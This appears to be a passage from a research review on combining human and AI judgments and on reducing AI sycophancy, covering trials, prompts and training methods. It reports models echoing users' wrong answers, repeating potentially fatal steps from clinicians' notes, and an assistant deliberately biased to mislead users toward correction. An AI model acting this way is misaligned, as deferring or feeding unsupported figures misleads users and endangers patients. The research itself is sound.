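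If all three answer independently, the tree's accuracy is the share of questions that the first person and the AI both get right, plus the share on which they disagree multiplied by the second person's accuracy. With two people who are each right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.826

The table shows what happens if the AI sees the first person's answer and copies it on some of the questions:

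| Copying rate | Both right | Both wrong | Disagreements | Accuracy of the tree | People needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 6% | 38% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| 50% | 63% | 18% | 19% | 76.3% | 1.19 |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 1 |

If the answers are independent, the tree is more accurate than the AI or either person alone. It is also more accurate than a majority vote of three such people, which would be right on 78.4% of questions. That vote needs an average of 2.42 people per question if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

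When the AI copies the first person's answer on half the questions, the tree does worse than the blind AI would have done alone. The AI's own accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, which accounts for 2.1 points of the tree's 6.3-point loss. The other 4.2 points are lost because the AI's errors now coincide more often with the first person's. Half as many questions go to a second person, so an organisation that tracked only its workload would see an improvement. But the share of questions on which a wrong answer passes without review triples, from 6% to 18%.

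The second person also has to judge independently. If they saw the first person's answer and copied it half the time, accuracy would again be 76.3%, even with a blind AI.

Even if the two people's judgments are fully independent, the tree can't improve on a very accurate AI. It overrules the AI only when both people give the opposite answer. Two independent people with 70% accuracy are right 84.5% of the time when they agree, so the tree beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below 84.5%. With a 95% accurate AI, the tree would be right on 88.9% of questions, about six percentage points below the AI alone.

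Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. In each, they combined people's independent answers with a machine's. The rule was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in all six, by margins ranging from 2.3 points for rearrest to 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human answers. It was also more accurate than votes of 15 people.

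The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, so the tree never achieved complementarity. This could have been predicted from the correlations in the data, because people's answers agreed with the machine's more than chance would produce. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other even more, which helps explain why replacing one human voter with a machine worked so well.

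The researchers chose the probability at which the machine's answer counted as a "yes" to make the tree as accurate as possible. This might have inflated the measured accuracy, but choosing the cut-off on some cases and testing it on others gave nearly the same result. In practice, the cut-off can also reflect which mistakes are worse. A cancer clinic could count the AI's answer as "malignant" even at a low probability, and then both doctors would have to call the mole benign to overrule it.

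Nobody actually used the tree in these tests. The researchers reassembled old answers, so the "second person" never knew there was a disagreement to settle. A real tiebreaker who knew might take more care or defer to whichever of the two seemed more authoritative. Presenting the case as an ordinary one would avoid these effects.

### When people keep their own wrong answers

Independent answers only give people a chance to correct a mistake, and a trial with kidney specialists and other doctors shows how often they miss it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants up to ten difficult written cases each and let them name up to three diagnoses per case. One group worked without AI. The other entered its diagnoses and confidence, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could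 revise once.

The group without AI included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of its answers, and the group with AI did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. AI assistance improved people's answers substantially, but the AI alone did almost 20 points better than the assisted group.

GPT-5 probably didn't cause the shortfall by copying the doctors' answers. The article describes GPT-5's suggestions as "frozen", which implies that the researchers generated them in advance from the cases alone. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial (REFINe)*, a copy of the trial's registration, calls the suggestions "real-time", which leaves some doubt. But the registered procedure has no step that passes a doctor's answer to the model, and it locks each case after the revision. The trial therefore seems close to the strict workflow, with both answers recorded before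 the comparison.

The main problem was that doctors didn't accept many of GPT-5's corrections. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor corrected only 85 of them. The remaining 93 errors make up roughly a third of the group's answers. If doctors had corrected a little over half of those 93, the group would have matched GPT-5's accuracy.

Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of the doctors' 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, 69 is about a quarter of the AI group's answers, and about a quarter of that group's answers were right at first, so the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was right too. The figure therefore probably overstates how well the doctors resisted bad advice.

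Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group had the right diagnosis in only 25.4% of its answers, 12 points below the group without AI. Some of that gap could be due to chance or to experience, since the AI group had a median of 10 years and the other group 15. But people may also put less effort into a first answer when they know that a strong AI's answer is coming. If so, an answer recorded before the AI's is shown can be independent but worse than the person's best. Lower effort on first answers would also inflate the 32-point rise within the AI group, so the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit.

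A second doctor would not necessarily settle a disagreement over an open-ended diagnosis. On a yes/no question, a tiebreaker has to side with one party, but when the diagnosis is open-ended, they may well name a third disease. Berger and colleagues think their rule may extend to open-ended problems, but they tested it only on questions with two possible answers.

### What separation costs

Answering first seems to add little time. The radiologists spent just over three minutes per image on average in both groups, and completion times in the kidney trial didn't differ significantly between doctors with and without AI. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about a minute longer per case when they answered before consulting the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The confirmation tree takes more work than a single person's decision because a second person has to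 look at every disagreement, which were 38% of questions in the worked example.

Users may still dislike the procedure. Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output at once, though with so few people this difference is uncertain. They also rated it lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), even though they took no longer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resent reopening a case they have just finished. Showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the person's would reduce these interruptions, but the study did not test this.

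The most serious drawback is lost context. A user's notes can contain facts as well as opinions, and an AI may give a worse answer without facts such as a patient's allergy or a client's budget. Lopez and colleagues found that models did better with an expert's notes, though partly by repeating them.

Separating observations from conclusions recovers much of this information. The case file that the AI reads should include "tender in the lower right abdomen" but not "probably appendicitis". Likewise, the system can copy an allergy from the user's profile in memory into the case file without the rest of the profile. Observations are not always independent of conclusions, since a doctor who suspects appendicitis is more likely to press on that part of the abdomen and record what she finds.

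The system can also ask the AI a second time, after locking the blind answer, by giving it the person's notes and recording this exposed answer next to the first. If the AI changes its diagnosis and points to a test result it hadn't seen, the person has learned something. If it can cite only the person's opinion, the person should give the change no weight as a second opinion. The extra call takes some computing time and a short wait, which is easy to justify for a diagnosis or a large investment but hard to justify for the wording of an email.

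## Making the model itself less dependent on the user's view

Sometimes the AI has to see what the user thinks. A doctor who wants a treatment plan checked must show the AI the plan, and a student who needs help with a proof must show their attempt. The AI can then stay independent only if the prompt's wording, the model's settings or its training limits how much the user's view sways it.

### Asking for a different view

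The cheapest remedy is to ask the model to think differently from people. Byun and Wilder tried this on the two sets of forecasts described earlier. One prompt told the model to predict people's mistakes and correct for them, another asked for contrarian reasoning, and a third asked the model to depart from its own first line of thought. Only one combination of prompt and dataset made the error correlation negative, which was the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments:

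| Prompt | Error correlation with people | Model's squared error | Squared error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 0.216 | 0.0285 | 0.00510 |
| Correct people's mistakes | 0.175 | 0.0230 | 0.00520 |
| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.213 | 0.0185 | 0.00519 |
| Contrarian | −0.338 | 0.0351 | 0.00490 |

The contrarian prompt raised the model's own error by 23%, yet it produced the best combined forecast, with an error about 6% lower than that of the best forecast from human predictions alone (0.00524). The prompt that made the model most accurate cut its error by 35%, but the resulting combined forecast improved on the human forecast by only 1%. Choosing a prompt by the model's accuracy would therefore have missed the best combined forecast. However, the gains over the human forecast are all small, and with 43 experiments the differences between them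 could be due to chance.

A less accurate forecast can help when its errors cancel the person's. Suppose the true value is 10 and a person says 14. Averaging this with an ordinary AI forecast of 13 gives 13.5. A contrarian forecast of 5 is further from the truth, but averaging it with the person's 14 gives 9.5. But if the person had correctly said 10, the same contrarian forecast would have lowered the average to 7.5.

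On ForecastBench, the contrarian prompt lowered the correlation from 0.963 to 0.498 and made the model more accurate, but the combined error hardly changed (0.154 to 0.153). Byun and Wilder also tested showing the model human forecasters' reasons on this dataset and asking it to reason differently, and the correlation rose slightly, to 0.985. The doubts about the dataset apply to these results too. In the other tests, the model didn't see a particular person's reasoning, so they measure how far a prompt can reduce shared habits but give little evidence about whether the model can resist a user's view.

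### An assistant biased in the opposite direction

A designer could also build the cancelling error into the assistant. Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025), in *Effective but untrustworthy*, tested this on 512 people in Japan. Participants judged whether a patient had a disease from pictures of invented cells made of dark and light tiles. The patient had the disease if more than half the tiles were dark. Participants judged the same 82 pictures three times, first alone, then with a fictional AI's verdict, then alone again.

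Most people overestimated the dark area. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five AIs, which differed in how much of the picture had to be dark before they called it positive. On the hardest pictures, with 43% to 53% dark tiles, people's accuracy was:

| AI | Calls a picture positive above | Accuracy of people with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bias in the same direction | 40% dark | 51% |
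| Moderate bias in the same direction | 45% dark | 62% |
| Accurate | 50% dark | 76% |
| Moderate bias in the opposite direction | 55% dark | 74% |
| Strong bias in the opposite direction | 60% dark | 70% |

The moderately opposed AI brought people's dividing line between positive and negative closest to 50%, but people who used it were no more accurate than those who used the unbiased AI. Shirasuna and colleagues consider the two AIs about equally effective.

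The choice of pictures favoured the opposed AIs. Most pictures in the 43% to 53% range are negative, and both opposed AIs label all of them negative, so they are right about 70% of the time. Of the AIs biased in the same direction as the user, the moderately biased one is right on less than two thirds of these pictures and the strongly biased one on less than a third. People may have done better with the opposed AIs because the advice was more often correct, even if the biases did not cancel out.

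Participants who had overestimated more at the start gave higher trust ratings to an AI that also overestimated (the correlations were about 0.4 to 0.5) and lower ratings to one that underestimated. An assistant biased in the opposite direction from its users may therefore lose the trust of the people it is meant to correct.

The theory behind the experiment shows when an opposite bias could work. Suppose the true figure is 50, a person believes 60, and they give the AI a weight *w* in their final estimate. To bring that estimate to exactly 50, the AI must say:

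50 − 10 × (1 − *w*) / *w*

If the person gives both estimates equal weight, the AI should say 40. If they give the AI's estimate a third of the weight, it should say 30, and if they accept its answer completely, it should say 50. The designer therefore has to know the direction and size of the person's bias and how much weight they will give the AI's estimate. An AI that says 40 would lead someone who had correctly said 50, and who weights both estimates equally, to a final estimate of 45.

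An opposite bias is most likely to help with numerical estimates by people who always err in the same direction, such as a planner who underestimates every cost. It will mislead people whose errors vary from question to question, and it will stop working on those who notice the bias and correct for it. It also means giving the user a figure that the AI's evidence doesn't support. An honest alternative, which Shirasuna and colleagues did not test, would be to give the accurate estimate and tell the user that their past estimates have run about 10 points too high.

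### Rewording the user's claim

Koyuturk and colleagues tried to teach users to keep assumptions out of their prompts, but software could also reword a prompt before the model answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied how the form of the user's input affects sycophancy. Their main finding, as summarised in *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), was that models are substantially more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions, and more so when the user writes in the first person. Dubois and colleagues used their results to develop a remedy that restates the user's claim as a question.

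Rewriting "I think this is reflux" as "Could this be reflux?" removes the user's endorsement, but the word "reflux" stays in the prompt and could still appear in the answer. "What could explain this pain?" would remove the word too, but then the AI can't comment on the user's idea.

Bhalla and Gligorić measured how the wording of a user's claim affected six models' answers. They added a claim to each question, once supporting a certain answer and once opposing it. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times as often the model gave that answer when the claim supported it. A score of 0 means the claim made no difference, and 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often. When Llama 4 Scout was asked to choose the better of two texts, confident commands produced a score of 1.83, which means it gave the supported answer almost 70 times as often. Claims worded as questions produced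 scores close to zero, however certain the user sounded.

Adding "Do not be sycophantic" and an instruction to ignore the user's premise partially helped some models but made others more sycophantic, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain. A longer prompt with ten worked examples did better. It had the model state what the user's claim suggested, consider the answer under the opposite claim, reason from general knowledge, and say what it would answer without the claim before deciding. On debate questions with claims of medium certainty, this prompt lowered Llama's score from 0.97 to 0.07.

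Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned slightly against its users' views on these questions, and the longer prompt strengthened this tendency, moving the average from −0.06 to about −0.23. With that prompt, the model still depended on the user's view, but in the opposite direction, giving an answer only about 60% as often when the user supported that answer as when the user opposed it.

A score of zero also doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would score zero. The debate questions had no correct answers, so the test couldn't measure accuracy. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the longer prompt doesn't make models less responsive to real evidence.

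### Telling the model that the user may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues kept the original text of the clinician's notes but gave the model reason to trust it less. They added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes, used a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described the user as an inexperienced clinician, or did both. They tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

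Misleading notes lowered the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and lowered Sonnet's share by 3.2 points and Gemini's by 2.9. All three prompts reversed the drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. With the statement of uncertainty, Sonnet included the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time, slightly more than the 70.5% without any notes.

The models kept the benefit of expert notes even when those notes carried the same disclaimer. This matters because software would have to add the disclaimer every time, since a clinician who is confidently wrong won't volunteer any doubt. Still, the models may just have repeated the notes, so this doesn't show that a model would weigh an expert's argument properly after reading that the expert was unsure.

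The prompts did less to improve the order of the list. Sonnet put the right diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs with misleading notes and in 43.0% with the added uncertainty, still a little below its blind result. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all, so a doctor who looks only at the first suggestion would have gained almost nothing with those two models.

Warnings about the user also made the models repeat fewer harmful recommendations from the notes, but the drop was mainly in the less dangerous ones. Averaged over the three models, the share of mildly harmful steps that appeared in at least one of 20 runs fell from 53.1% to 20.7%. For potentially fatal steps, it fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%.

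GPT-5 was the clearest failure. When given no warning, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps. When warned, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, depending on the prompt. These percentages imply 27 such steps, so the apparent increase, from 11 to 14, could be chance. But there is no sign that the warnings made GPT-5 safer on these steps, which matter most.

### More reasoning and repeated answers

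Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can also reduce the effect of misleading notes, as it did for GPT-5 and for Qwen3-80B, whose loss fell from 11.7 to 3.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points and did not consistently benefit from more reasoning. GPT-5 also became much harder to correct when it reasoned, as the corrigibility figures showed, so more reasoning can protect a blind judgment but make later discussion less useful.

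A different safeguard relies on models not repeating the same bad advice every time. From the 20 runs of each case, Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half. Averaged over all 21 model variants, this removed most of the harmful steps that the models had taken from the clinician:

| Possible harm | Steps repeated in at least one run | Steps left after the filter |
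|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter also removed good advice. When the notes came from an expert, it kept 73.1% of the helpful steps and discarded 20.5%. Lopez and colleagues consider this a favourable trade, but its value depends on which steps are discarded. Losing an optional blood test matters much less than losing the one scan that would have revealed a tumour.

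The table also exaggerates the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise have asked the AI once. A step that appears in only one of 20 runs counts as repeated in the first column, but a single answer would contain it 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, a step that the model suggests 30% of the time passes the filter only about 2% of the time. But a step that it suggests 70% of the time passes about 95% of the time, so the doctor is more likely to see that step with the filter than in a single answer.

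Majority filtering therefore works against occasional copying but not consistent copying. It removed every potentially fatal step for ten of the 21 variants, but left 29.6% of such steps for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Training a model to answer as if it hadn't seen the opinion

Prompts and filters leave the model unchanged. An early attempt to change it, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), trained Google's PaLM models on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim didn't depend on the user's opinion. The training worked best when it excluded claims that the model couldn't classify as true or false on its own.

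Consistency training needs no separate set of ideal answers, because the model's own blind answers serve as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without any opinion and save its answer.
2. Add an opinion to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
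3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the question with the opinion.
4. Test it on new questions, with and without opinions.

They measured how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user suggested, and how often it answered correctly when the user suggested nothing:

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before → after | Correct without an opinion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
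| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The strongest model, Gemini, had the least to gain, and it lost about a point of accuracy on ordinary questions. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained it on saved answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on those questions fell to 66.4%. Training it to prefer the answer it gave without seeing the user's view over its sycophantic one lowered its resistance to sycophancy from 86% to 73%.

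The researchers also tried matching the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, instead of its words. They trained the model to process the part of the prompt after the opinion as it would have without the opinion. In the Gemma models, this reduced sycophancy about as well as matching words did, but it made no clear difference in Gemini.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed what the model learns from. Instead of imitating a saved answer, the model writes its own answer to the question with the opinion. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, then scores each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer:

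penalty = log P(token | model in training, with opinion) − log P(token | frozen copy, without opinion)

If the user's opinion raises the model's probability of writing "C" from 10% to 60%, the penalty for "C" is log 6, or about 1.8. Training reduces the average penalty, so the model learns to avoid the steps that lead it toward the user's answer.

In three open models of up to 30 billion parameters, the new method lowered the average rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on saved answers lowered it to 11.2%. After subtracting coincidental matches, the effect of the user's opinion was only 1% to 3%. Accuracy on questions without opinions hardly changed. On general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, training on saved answers lowered the scores of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points, while the new method lowered them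 by about 7 at most.

In the running example, copying half of the user's answers lowers oracle accuracy from 94% to 82%. Training that halved the copying rate would raise it to 88%. Training that eliminated copying would restore it to 94% but no higher, because the AI learns to give its blind answer, which includes any bias it shared with the user from the start.

Consistency training can also amplify sycophancy in models that researchers have deliberately made flawed, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) creates one such model by training it on examples in which users correctly answer arithmetic problems and the model confirms their answers. After this training, the model confirms wrong answers too.

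### Evidence and mere assertion

In both consistency studies, the user's opinion always favoured a wrong answer, so ignoring it could only help. In real use, the opinion may come from a specialist who is usually right, or it may come with a test result that settles the question. If sycophancy means giving assertions too much weight, as Shapira and colleagues argue, then giving them none is also a mistake, because they can be evidence.

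*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training against sycophancy makes models stubborn. The researchers put questions to four small open models. When a model answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. Before the training against sycophancy, the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers under pressure and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. They corrected fewer when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

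The researchers then trained each model on each of four datasets to resist pressure. Resistance improved in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in nine of those 12 the model also became less likely to accept evidence in at least one of the two forms. Some losses were only a point or two, but others were large. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 points less often, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after reading the note fell by 54 points.

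Final accuracy alone can hide such a loss. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the user challenges every answer but gives evidence only when the model is wrong. A model that abandons 70% of its right answers and accepts 60% of the corrections ends with 36 right answers. If training lowers those rates to 35% and 5%, it ends with 53, even though it now ignores almost all the evidence.

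Joint training, which taught models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections, worked better. On questions about little-known people and works, Llama 3.1 gave in 47 points less often and accepted corrections 14 to 20 points more often, so the two goals don't always conflict. But in seven of the 16 combinations, joint training failed to improve both. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same model components drive both behaviours, which fits Shapira and colleagues' result that disabling weights involved in deference also made models accept fewer corrections.

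The notes in this test were always genuine, so a model that believed every document would have got a perfect score for updating. A fuller test would also include misleading notes, and opinions given without evidence by people whose past accuracy is known.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into the training reward, which has separate terms for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the evidence provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement and being correct. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy in five models on every measure used in the study. It also reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a separate test with forms of pressure that the training hadn't included.

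### Training a model to add what the person missed

All these methods try to stop the user's view from making the AI worse. A model could instead learn to be useful where people are weak, an idea that goes back at least to Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar's *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). Ordinary training penalises a mistake equally whether or not a person would have caught it. Training for complementarity scores the result the person and the model reach together, so it penalises a mistake more where the person is also likely to be wrong.

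Such a model can be less accurate alone and still be a better partner. In the running example, the person is right on 70% of questions, and pairing them with the 80% AI gives an oracle accuracy of 94%. Suppose another AI is right on 70% of the questions the person gets right and 95% of those the person gets wrong. Its own accuracy is 77.5%, but oracle accuracy rises to 98.5%. However, the person has to be better at rejecting this AI's mistakes, because on 21% of all questions the person is right and the AI is wrong, compared with 14% for the first AI.

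The complementary half of Amin, Yin and Khanna's two-model system follows this approach with image classifiers. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, apply it to a language model that sees an existing recommendation and looks for relevant facts that the recommendation overlooked. They define the value of those facts as:

value = best accuracy with the recommendation and the facts − best accuracy with the recommendation alone

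A fact that only repeats the reasons for the recommendation has no value by this measure, however important it is. To train the model, Guo and colleagues follow four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in each text, such as the findings in a radiology report.
2. A statistical model estimates how the true outcome depends on those facts and on the recommendation.
3. For each case, the researchers select the smallest set of facts that most improves on the recommendation, and train the assistant to produce it.
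4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant in proportion to the improvement. It gets no reward for facts that aren't in the text, and full reward for staying silent when there is nothing to add.

In an experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a large group of raters. Participants always saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, and for some conversations they got extra help. They were right 60.9% of the time with the facts from the trained assistant, compared with 49.8% without extra help. When they saw direct predictions from a model trained on the same task, they were right 48.2% of the time, although those predictions contained more useful information than the facts did.

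People may therefore find it easier to use a missing fact than a competing verdict. The result doesn't establish complementarity, because participants without extra help did no better than chance, and copying the prediction model might have worked better than either kind of help. Also, the recommendation came from other people, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would respond to facts that their own first judgment had missed. Guo and colleagues say their method could also be used to point out such facts.

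Two physicians who reviewed examples from heart cases found most of the facts relevant, but in one case the assistant had missed the patient's history of heart problems. The method depends on the first language model to find the facts and discards rare facts because there is too little data on them. It also needs past cases with both recommendations and true outcomes, and the assistant may need retraining as people learn from it and stop missing the same facts.

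*Compositional RL* (2026) rewards a language model directly for the success of the group it works in. This training produced the best partner in 21 of 24 settings, and a model's value to a group had little to do with how accurate it was when working alone. All the partners were language models, which can supply as many practice decisions as the training needs. Doing the same with people would require very many human decisions or a realistic simulation of how people respond to advice. If the simulated people followed only advice that agreed with them, the training could reward the assistant for agreeing.
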